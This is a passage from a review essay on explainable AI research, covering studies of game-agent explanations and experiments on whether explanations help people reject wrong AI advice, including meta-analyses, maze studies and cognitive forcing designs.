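The same research group turned to a review procedure after trying twice to improve the explanations themselves. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues look back on both attempts in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*. One was Anderson and colleagues' experiment with saliency maps and reward bars. The agent controlled a tank surrounded by four quadrants and chose which one to attack. At each of 14 decisions, people predicted the agent's choice before they saw the choice and its explanation.

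Reward bars helped people predict the agent's choices more than saliency maps did. But in every group, the share of correct predictions varied widely between decisions, and no group clearly improved with practice. Explanations of earlier decisions did not let people reliably predict later ones. In a 2020 paper by Anderson and colleagues, the most effective explanations also took significantly more mental effort.

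The researchers suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because it had no coherent model of its world. They built the StarCraft agent, which does predict future states, and showed it to 22 students with some experience of strategy games. All the students watched the same agent make the same moves, but half saw the tree of predictions and half saw only the agent's ratings of its immediate options. Students who saw the tree made 48 remarks that used the explanation to discuss the agent's reasoning, compared with 20 from the other half. Nine of the 48 remarks reported bugs, as did four of the 20.

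But a remark counted as a bug report even if the student merely found the explanation confusing. The counts are therefore evidence that the tree gave people more to reason about, but not that they found more real faults. Students also had to invent a way of working through the explanation while trying to understand it, and noticing this led the researchers to the Army's method.

### Showing what the agent expected to see

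Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, compared an explanation with no explanation in a randomised experiment with 70 people recruited online. Participants saw an agent failing to make coffee in a kitchen built with Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not work out the answer from common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed the kitchen after training the agent, and participants had to identify the change. They chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of how it had changed, so a random guess would be right one time in 16.

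The agent has a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action. Singh and colleagues also trained a reverse model, which takes an action and the state that follows it and generates the state that should have come before. If the agent walks past an ingredient it should have picked up, the world model predicts the result of picking it up. The reverse model then generates a scene in which the agent would have picked it up.

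All participants saw a video and four snapshots of the agent at work. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot, while the 33 in the control group did not.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
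| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The explanation more than doubled the share of correct answers, and people took about as long with it (3.6 minutes per scenario) as without it (3.7 minutes). The control group saw everything except the generated pictures, so this is much better evidence than the StarCraft experiment that the explanation itself helped.

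However, the task suited this explanation unusually well. The researchers deliberately trained each agent in one unchanging kitchen so that it would fail when something was different. The reverse model learned from the same kitchen, so its pictures probably looked much like the scene before the change, and people could find the answer by spotting the difference between two pictures. If an agent has trained in thousands of kitchens, a picture of one in which it would have acted correctly might differ from the real one in many ways that didn't cause the error. The researchers also made sure that one of the four snapshots showed the moment when the agent first went wrong, so participants did not have to find that moment themselves.

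People did worst when the missing object was one the recipe didn't need. Even with the generated pictures, nearly three-quarters of them got it wrong. In that scenario, the agent had come to depend on something irrelevant to its task, like the Breakout agent that read the hint pixels. People who think about what the task requires have little reason to suspect such an object.

The explanation group also reported more trust in the system, even though they had just watched the agent fail in four ways. Knowing why a system failed can be a good reason to trust it in other situations, but Singh and colleagues didn't ask participants to predict where the agent would work and where it would fail again.

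### Testing an idea about the fault

In the studies above, the researchers chose what people saw. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) instead let people request clips of an agent driving on a motorway. Users choose from menus how a clip should begin and end, such as "start in lane 1 behind a car and finish in lane 4", and the program searches its recordings for a match. All 13 participants in the fault-finding study were graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning, so the study did not test non-experts.

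The car drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen. It then switched to a second program whose goal was to hit other cars. Participants watched two clips of this, learned that the car was trying to hit others, and suggested what might trigger this behavior. Eight of them then tested their ideas by requesting clips, while five watched videos chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, the standard summary method.

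Four of the eight people who could request clips eventually named the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who watched summaries. The groups are far too small to establish a difference. Four of the five people in the summary group had suggested the right trigger after the first two clips, but three of them later gave it up for a broader answer that was only partly right. Some complained that they could not request the clips they needed to rule out an idea. In the other group, only two of the eight had the right idea at the start, but people could look for counterexamples, and most revised their ideas.

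In a separate test, Amitai and colleagues checked only whether 40 lay people understood the menus. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions, in which they matched requests to clips or written descriptions. This suggests that people without training can ask for specific evidence, but not that they would know which evidence to ask for.

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, also let people repair the agent. Their 13 participants were not experts in reinforcement learning, though eight had a background in computer science. They worked with a bot playing a copy of *Super Mario Bros.*, on a level designed to make it fail in three places. In one, the bot ran into enemies whenever there were coins above it. In another, it hit its head on a platform while trying to jump on an enemy, and in the third, it jumped in circles near a trapped enemy.

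A participant could pause the game and ask a question, such as why the bot didn't jump to the right. The program replied with sentences about the bot's current goal, the danger it predicted and what would have to change on the screen for it to make that jump. The participant could then edit the explanation by choosing a better action and goal from menus. The program retrained the bot on similar situations in 5 to 30 seconds, and the participant watched it try again.

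Twelve of the 13 people got the bot to the end of the level, and they spent about 25 minutes on average fixing the three bugs. The task had little in common with the StarCraft one, where the results looked far worse. Mario's failures were obvious because he died or got stuck, and people could keep trying corrections until one worked. In the StarCraft experiment, the researchers refused to say whether a reported problem was real. The Mario experiment also had no comparison group working without explanations, so trial and error may explain much of the success.

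People can also repair a fault without knowing what caused it. The participants fixed these bugs even though Arzate Cruz and Igarashi had not established the causes. The researchers tried to fix the same bugs by changing the bot's rewards, but none of the eight new bots they trained overcame the problem with the coins. They suspected that this bug came from the bot's inaccurate predictions about the game and that the others came from badly chosen rewards, but said they needed a better way to establish the causes.

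*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) combines this freedom to ask questions with the Army's review. It presents a tool for people who have just built a house in Minecraft with an AI teammate. They can replay the task from either player's point of view and ask GPT-4, a language model, what the teammate saw and did. The paper's stated contributions are the tool and the Minecraft test environment, so it doesn't measure how many errors people find.

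The chat may also add errors of its own. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a language model explained a robot's behaviour from its logs, and the explanations were clear but not always accurate. A person can check a claim about what the teammate did against the video, but a claim about why it did so is much harder to check because the video doesn't show the teammate's reasons.

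## Do explanations help people reject wrong advice on single decisions?

When people get one AI recommendation about one case and have to accept it or decide differently, adding an explanation usually changes their accuracy very little, and in some experiments it led them to accept more wrong advice. People who use AI at work face this situation more often than the one in the game experiments, where people spent minutes studying one or two agents and usually knew that something was wrong.

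### Two rates behind one accuracy score

Most studies report how often people's final decisions are right. This score combines two rates. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, then

accuracy = p × (rate of accepting right advice) + (1 − p) × (rate of correcting wrong advice)

Rejecting wrong advice does not always lead to the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, only the right answer remains, but on a question with four options, a person may choose another wrong one.

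Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right.

| | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that people accept, of 80 | 56 (70%) | 68 (85%) |
| Wrong advice that people correct, of 20 | 10 (50%) | 6 (30%) |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 66 | 74 |

Accuracy rises by eight points although people catch four fewer errors, because they accept more advice and most of the advice here is good. As with the loan clerk in the first section, only the threshold has changed much, since d′ is about 0.5 in both columns.

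With a less accurate AI, the same change would do harm. The explanation raises people's accuracy by 15 percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by 20 when the AI is wrong. If p is the share of cases the AI gets right, overall accuracy rises only if 15p is greater than 20(1 − p), so the AI must be right more than 57% of the time. If it were right half the time, accuracy would fall from 60% to 57.5%. An explanation that only persuades people to follow the AI can therefore look helpful in a study that uses a very accurate AI.

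In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed right advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with written ones, a significant increase. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At these rates, explanations would make people's decisions more accurate overall if the AI were right more than about a third of the time, even though people caught no more errors. The paper warns that the result is not evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

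### When the AI is no better than the person

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that earlier studies had mostly used AI systems that were much more accurate than the participants. In one study, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so participants would have done better on average by accepting every recommendation.

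Bansal and colleagues selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Crowd workers decided whether beer reviews and book reviews were mostly positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, trained separately for each task. It was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and on 65% of the 20 law-school questions. Each group had about 100 people, who learned after each answer whether it was right.

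Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and some groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For law-school questions, it was a short argument for the AI's answer. The researchers found no software that could write reasonable arguments, so one of them condensed the explanations in a test-preparation book and wrote similar ones for the wrong options. These arguments were therefore not based on how RoBERTa reached its answers.

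Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, list the average scores:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI's answer and confidence | The same, plus an explanation of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | 88% |
| Book reviews | 87.5% | 84% | 90.5% | 92% |
| Law-school questions | 58% | 65% | 69.5% | 68.5% |

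People with the AI's help did better on all three tasks than people or the AI alone. On average, adding an explanation made no significant difference on any task. But people did better with an explanation than with the confidence figure alone when the AI was right, and worse on the beer reviews and the law-school questions when it was wrong.

Book reviews were the exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, so people may have learned to rely on it less. About 30% of the people who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered law-school questions.

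The evidence about wrong advice is more limited than the number of participants suggests. An AI that is 84% accurate makes only eight mistakes on 50 reviews, and one that is 65% accurate makes seven on 20 questions. Everyone who worked on a task saw the same mistakes, so one or two unusual reviews could explain why the results differed between book and beer reviews.

The researchers also tried to make people more sceptical when the AI was uncertain, by highlighting evidence for both answers whenever its confidence was below the median. In one example, the AI wrongly judged a book review to be positive with 62.7% confidence, and the screen marked both the most positive and the most negative sentence. People agreed with the AI less often in these uncertain cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The 25 uncertain cases in each set of reviews included seven of the AI's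 eight mistakes, but the AI was right about the other 18, so people who doubted it there could reject good advice.

Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Bansal and colleagues read a sample of participants' comments on how they had worked with the AI. Of those who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% described using them as a check, while 9% had used them to read faster.

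### A formula that everyone could see

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a more complete explanation, which showed the AI's entire calculation. In four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers estimated the prices of flats, most of them with help from a statistical model. The simpler of its two versions was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

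Some people saw the model's calculation and others saw only the price it predicted. The model used two facts about each flat for some groups and eight for others. Everyone saw all eight facts, and the researchers chose flats for which the two versions nearly always gave the same rounded price. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

Neither version considered how the number of bathrooms compares with the number of bedrooms, so both overpriced small flats with many bathrooms. To test whether people would notice, the researchers invented a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives

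$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The second and third bathrooms account for $700,000 of this. A person who thinks about what a buyer would pay for a one-bedroom flat should estimate a price well below the model's.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-part formula best predicted the model's prices. On ordinary flats, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the prices of the eight-part version. On the flat with three bathrooms, people who saw how the price was calculated stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. A second experiment with prices a tenth as high gave the same result. The differences were modest, roughly 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations when calculated from the reported tests.

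An invented flat has no true price, so this result shows how far people's estimates were from the model's, but not how accurate they were. The experiments also included a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The two-part formula priced it at $1,190,000, but it had sold for $649,000. People who saw any version of the model made worse estimates of this flat than people who had no model. It is less clear whether showing the calculation made estimates worse. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report that people who saw it made less accurate estimates than people who saw the model without it, but that the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

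The formula on the participants' screens contained the cause of the error, and the researchers had used the same formula to work out which flats the model would overprice. But the researchers were looking for weaknesses in the model, as people in the game experiments were, while the participants were trying to price a flat.

In the third experiment, people priced all twelve flats before they knew that there would be a model. They then saw the model's price next to their own estimate and could revise it. The researchers measured how much they did so with a quantity called weight of advice:

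weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's price and u₂ is the person's final estimate. A value of 0 means the person ignored the model, and 1 means they adopted its price. This measure did not differ significantly between people who saw the two-part formula and people who saw only the prices from the eight-part version. Seeing a calculation also no longer made people significantly worse at correcting the inflated prices.

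The fourth experiment returned to the original order, with the model's price shown first. Half of the participants also saw a red message about the flat's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the calculation again stayed closer to the inflated prices than people who didn't. With the message, they did as well as the other group on the flat from the earlier experiments. On an even stranger flat, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the gap between the groups fell from about 0.35 to 0.16 standard deviations with the message and was no longer significant.

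### What the meta-analyses measure

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. To make them comparable, researchers usually divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores, so a result of 0.5 means the averages differ by half a standard deviation.

Schemmer and colleagues compared people given AI advice with explanations to people given only the advice. They found 11 suitable comparisons, two of which tested confidence figures rather than explanations in the usual sense. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made the same comparison with three times as many articles and excluded studies in which people had to guess the AI's answer.

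In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked more broadly whether people working with AI do better than the people or the AI alone, whichever is more accurate. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a newer version of this work, in which AI agents search for studies, extract the results and update the analysis.

| Meta-analysis | What it compares | Average difference (95% interval) |
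|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Advice with and without explanations | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | Advice with and without explanations | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| *AutoAnalysis* | Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

Haag's average is the best available estimate of how much explanations improve accuracy, and it is tiny, at 0.09 standard deviations. In the studies that Schemmer and colleagues list, people's scores often had a standard deviation of around 10 percentage points, so this would mean about one extra correct decision in 100. Even that may be too high, because the difference was only 0.05 and not significant in the studies that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of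 explanation did not make a significant difference.

None of the four averages separates out the cases in which the AI was wrong. A gain of one correct decision per 100 could mean that people caught a few more of the AI's errors, or that they caught far fewer but accepted more of its right advice. For example, if the AI is right 80% of the time, accepting its right advice 5 percentage points more often adds four correct decisions per 100, while correcting its wrong advice 15 points less often removes three, for a net gain of one.

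Individual studies also point in different directions. Schemmer and colleagues' results suggest that the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. In one of the more encouraging studies, Buçinca and colleagues asked people whether meals contained more than a certain share of fat. According to Schemmer and colleagues' summary, example-based explanations helped people recognise the AI's errors better, although people preferred and trusted rule-based ones.

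Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 370 results from 106 experiments and found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI worked together. This evidence is less direct than Haag's because some of the comparisons are between experiments that also differed in tasks and participants. Vaccaro's clearest finding was that people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task (effect size 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

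Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from one study. The clearest contrast is between two tasks on which the AI was right 73% of the time. People classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Even if they accepted all of its right answers, they must have corrected at least 63% of its wrong ones, because (90 − 73) / 27 is about 0.63. People recognised fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have reached by always accepting its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, knowing about birds helped people catch errors more than explanations did on average in these meta-analyses.

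### Why explanations add so little

People may treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, whatever it contains. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which people believed long, plausible explanations without examining them closely. If so, explanations should make people accept more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, as they did in Bansal and colleagues' experiments with beer reviews and law-school questions. Schemmer and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment on choosing insulin doses, in which people who saw explanations agreed with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

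The flat-price results fit this idea poorly. If a visible calculation made the model seem competent, people should have followed it more closely on ordinary flats as well as on strange ones, but on ordinary flats they did not. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in the two-part formula, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but did not follow it any more closely.

Cau and Spano (2025) looked at people's need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of the individual case made people with a low need for cognition accept less wrong advice, but made people with a high need for cognition accept more. This result is also hard to explain if people mainly accept explanations without thinking about them, because we would then expect roughly the opposite.

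Another possibility is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The results for the real flat with two bathrooms are good evidence for it, because people who saw the model's price, whether or not they also saw its calculation, did worse than people who had no model. But anchoring on the AI's answer can't fully explain the harm from explanations, because the groups with and without explanations saw the same answer.

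Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that participants may also have anchored on their own guesses. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's price before they saw it. Those who saw the formula guessed more accurately, so they had a higher number in mind for the strange flat. But the fourth experiment left out the guessing, and seeing the formula still made people worse at correcting the model, so the effect doesn't require this kind of anchoring.

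In the third experiment, people made their own estimates first, which is one form of "cognitive forcing", and the harm disappeared. Anchoring would explain this, but overload would explain it equally well, because these people had also looked at every flat before there was a formula to distract them.

Overload means that the extra detail distracts people from the case itself. The red message is the best evidence for it, since people who saw the calculation improved once something drew their attention to the bathrooms. But a message that points at the problem would probably also help people who were anchored or too trusting. If overload were the only cause, people should also have corrected the model less well when the calculation had eight parts than when it had two, yet Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw no strong effect of the number of parts. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence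 Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), AI predictions tended to help people, but explanations added no specific benefit. Schemmer and colleagues report that the researchers suspected overload there too, but this suspicion was untested.

Highlighting words in a review may lead people to read too little, but it is unlikely to overload them. Bansal and colleagues describe a review that opens positively and ends negatively. A reader who sees only the opening highlighted could stop there and miss the negative ending. In Carton and colleagues' study of abusive online comments, which Schemmer and colleagues summarise, highlighting made people miss more abusive comments but flag fewer harmless ones. Carton and colleagues suspected that people had paid less attention to the unhighlighted text. Effort may matter more for the law-school questions, because checking an argument can take almost as long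 as answering the question.

No single cause fits all these results. Misplaced trust best fits the results for written arguments, selective reading fits those for highlights, and overload, perhaps combined with anchoring, fits those for the price formula. Most of the experiments compared explanations with no explanations, so they cannot separate these causes. The red message came closest to a direct test because it changed what people noticed but not the model's price or calculation.

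Explanations may also have effects that scores on the current case don't measure. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that explanations could teach people which features of a task matter and so improve their own judgment over time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw signs of such learning in a pilot study, where people estimated the price of each new flat before seeing the model's price. People who had seen the two-part formula on earlier flats made estimates that were closer to the model's. But they may also learn the formula's flaws, such as adding $350,000 for every bathroom.

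## When is an explanation easier to check than the answer?

Explanations made little difference on average in the experiments on single decisions, but they clearly helped people reject wrong suggestions about large mazes. Finding a path through such a maze is slow, and following one already on the screen is much easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it, usually without realizing it, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth the effort. An explanation should then reduce overreliance only if it makes checking take less effort than doing the task.

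### The cost and benefit of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues put their account in words, but a simple inequality captures most of it. A person checks if

q × B > c

Here q is the chance that the AI is wrong, B is the value of replacing a wrong answer with a right one, and c is the effort of checking, measured in the same units as B. The inequality assumes that a person who checks always gets the right answer.

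Suppose the AI is wrong about one maze in five and each right answer earns 50 cents. Before subtracting effort, checking then gains an average of 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents per maze. Solving an easy maze takes 2 cents' worth of effort, and a hard one takes 20. Following a highlighted path takes 1 cent's worth on the easy maze and 3 on the hard one. One time in five, the person finds a mistake in the path and still has to solve the maze, so checking the hard maze this way takes an average of 3 + 0.2 × 20 = 7 cents' worth of effort. Written directions are harder to follow and take 15 cents' worth on the hard maze, which brings the total to 15 + 0.2 × 20 = 19 cents.

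| How the person checks | Effort | Worth it for 10 cents? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, solving it | 2 cents | Yes |
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 1.4 cents | Yes |
| Hard maze, solving it | 20 cents | No |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 7 cents | Yes |
| Hard maze, written directions | 19 cents | No |

People would check the easy maze with or without a highlighted path, but on the hard maze checking is worthwhile only with the path. A larger reward could also make checking worthwhile. At $1.50 per right answer, the gain would be 30 cents, and people would solve the hard maze themselves.

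Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it were wrong only once in 50 mazes, checking would gain 1 cent on average, while following the path on the hard maze would cost 3.4 cents. A person who accepted every answer would then be choosing sensibly, but would catch no errors.

### Five maze studies

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people recruited online. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy that people achieved alone in pilot tests. The mazes measured 10 × 10 squares (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard). Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a path from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

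The first study, with 340 people, varied the difficulty of the maze. The second added 170 people who read the path as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"). The fourth tested payment on 114 people, who earned 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Read as differences in log-odds, the paper's estimates give the following odds ratios for accepting a wrong suggestion:

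| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Medium against easy maze, suggestion only | 53 | 13 to 240 |
| Easy maze, suggestion only against highlighted path | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Medium maze, the same | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Hard maze, the same | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Medium maze, written directions against highlighted path | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Hard maze, the same | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
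| Hard maze, 1 cent against 50 cents | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| Hard maze with payments, suggestion only against highlighted path | 11.8 | 5.6 to 28.8 |

An odds ratio of 5.7 means that a person who accepts 20% of wrong suggestions with the highlighted path would accept about 59% without it. People were also more accurate overall on the hard mazes with the path.

The evidence that the path helps on hard mazes is good, since the payment study found the same effect with new participants. The evidence that it doesn't help on easy mazes is much weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues count the easy-maze result as support for their prediction of no difference, but the interval runs from 0.2 to 8.8, which includes the effect they found on hard mazes. People accepted few wrong suggestions on easy mazes, so an explanation could not have reduced that number by much.

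Written directions gave the same route as the highlighted path, but people who read them accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who saw no explanation. This fits the idea that the effort of checking matters. It also counts against the idea that any explanation makes an AI seem more competent, because people would then have accepted more wrong suggestions when they had the directions. However, the researchers recruited the group with written directions later and compared it with people from the first study, so they did not randomly assign people to the different explanations.

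In the third study, the researchers made errors even easier to spot. For 16 people, the path stopped at the wall it should not have crossed, and for 15 others, it turned blue after the wall. Nobody in the second group accepted a wrong suggestion. With 15 people and three wrong suggestions each, the true acceptance rate could still be a few percent. A program that colours the path must detect the crossing, so it could reject the suggestion without asking anyone.

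The bonus had a clear effect, but a smaller one than showing the path. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion to about two-fifths of what they had been, while showing the path cut them to about a twelfth. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos describes the bonus as a stand-in for other benefits, such as a more interesting task, but that doesn't show whether real stakes work like a bonus.

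The last study measured how much 76 people would pay for an explanation. They chose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and fewer credits for a maze that also had an explanation. The smaller offer started at 50 and went up or down after each choice. If it ended at 70, the explanation was worth 30 credits to that person. People gave up 17 more credits for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on an easy one, and 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. On the medium mazes, 19 credits were worth about 2 cents.

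These prices follow the pattern the cost-benefit account predicts, but they are rough. The rule for adjusting the offer could raise it above a price the person had already accepted. People may also have wanted the path because it saved them work, whether or not it helped them catch errors.

### Explanations that verify the answer

A highlighted path through a maze is an unusually good explanation because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall, without knowing about AI or judging what is plausible. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the suggestion is right, however the AI found it.

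*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) compares such a path to what computer scientists call a certificate, a proposed solution that is quick to check even if the problem is slow to solve. One example is a colouring of a network's points that uses three colours and gives no two connected points the same one. Finding a colouring can take an enormous search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection.

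A valid path proves that the suggested exit is right, but an AI could also name the right exit and draw a route that crosses a wall, so a crossed wall doesn't prove the exit wrong. In the maze studies, every right suggestion came with a valid path, so participants could treat a crossed wall as a certain sign of error. That would be risky with an ordinary AI system.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that few do. They illustrate this with two explanations that highlight text. In one, an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. A reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. In the other, an AI wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The reader has to read the rest of the review to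 tell whether it is positive overall.

Fok and Weld also classified 29 published tests of explanations. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but they made these judgments after the results were public, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

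A small change to the task can make a good explanation useless. Suppose a person has to decide which of three exits has the shortest route, and the AI draws a route to the one it recommends. The person can see that the route is valid but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit would solve this, though they did not test it. Even then, the person would have to trust that each route drawn is the shortest one to that exit.

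Verification can make even a poor AI useful. In another of their examples, the AI classifies only 10% of images correctly, but its explanations let people recognise every right answer. A person who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with the AI's help. Someone who is right 50% of the time alone would reach only 55%, despite catching all the AI's errors.

### Beyond puzzles

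Four of the five successful tests in Fok and Weld's review involved answering questions, so the evidence for this idea doesn't come only from mazes. But Vasconcelos and colleagues turned to mazes only after two studies with Wikipedia articles failed to show a large effect. In those studies, people answered a question about either one paragraph or five, and the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. The researchers stopped both studies early. They suspect that five paragraphs were still too easy, since at least 17 of the 57 people who had the longer text and no explanation in the second study described skimming or searching it. Their guess is reasonable, but it also means the result depends heavily on the task being hard to do and easy to check.

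*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports one experiment in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and another in which 210 people did a more everyday task, correcting spelling and grammar. Each person received a suggested solution with a full explanation, part of one or none. Partial explanations, which are meant to make people complete the reasoning themselves, reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which partial solutions also worked better than no explanation but less well than complete ones, as we would expect if ease of checking matters most.

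Labelling text is a less favourable case. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who saw a language model's explanations agreed with its labels more often than people who didn't. The paper notes that reading and checking a written explanation takes considerable effort, perhaps as much as labelling the text. For factual questions, though, people can look for outside evidence. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) observed people answering questions with ChatGPT and found that they took contradictions in its explanations as a warning and looked for sources to check the details. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of how well a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, and finds that raising that score requires information from outside the model.

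Explanations can also improve decisions by supplying information that people lack, even if they don't prove the answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates the value of this information in two earlier experiments. When people judged whether texts were positive or negative, most explanations added almost nothing that people didn't already know, and a pilot test without explanations could have revealed this. When people looked for deceptive texts, the explanations contained useful information and led to better decisions. Fok and Weld classify highlighted words in deceptive reviews as an explanation that doesn't allow verification, so this result suggests that their requirement of verification is too strict for decisions in general. The result doesn't show that people caught more of the AI's errors.

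### Making people think before they accept

Another remedy is to change how people use the explanation, not the explanation itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes methods that explain the system from methods that make people weigh the evidence themselves. The second group includes cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick decisions. They come from fields such as medicine and aviation, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples.

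Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 people. Participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and explained how its proposed substitutes compared in carbohydrates and flavour. It identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the forcing designs, people either decided before they saw the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and some had no help from the AI.

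| | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient in all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected, but their overall accuracy barely changed. Buçinca and colleagues don't report how often people rejected right advice, but the other figures imply that forcing made this more common. For people who saw the explanation at once, 56% = 0.75r + 0.25 × 8%, where r is their accuracy when the AI was right, so r = 72%. The same calculation for forcing gives 67%. In 100 decisions, people with forcing would correct about five more errors but lose about four right answers. At these rates, forcing would lower accuracy if the AI were right more than about 79% of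 the time. The estimate is rough, and the drop from 72% to 67% could be due to chance.

Every group with an AI also saw an explanation, so the experiment measures the effect of forcing, not of explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by making blind acceptance take more time or effort. A person who has to wait 30 seconds anyway saves less time by not thinking. A highlighted path instead makes checking easier, and it doesn't give people a reason to reject right answers.

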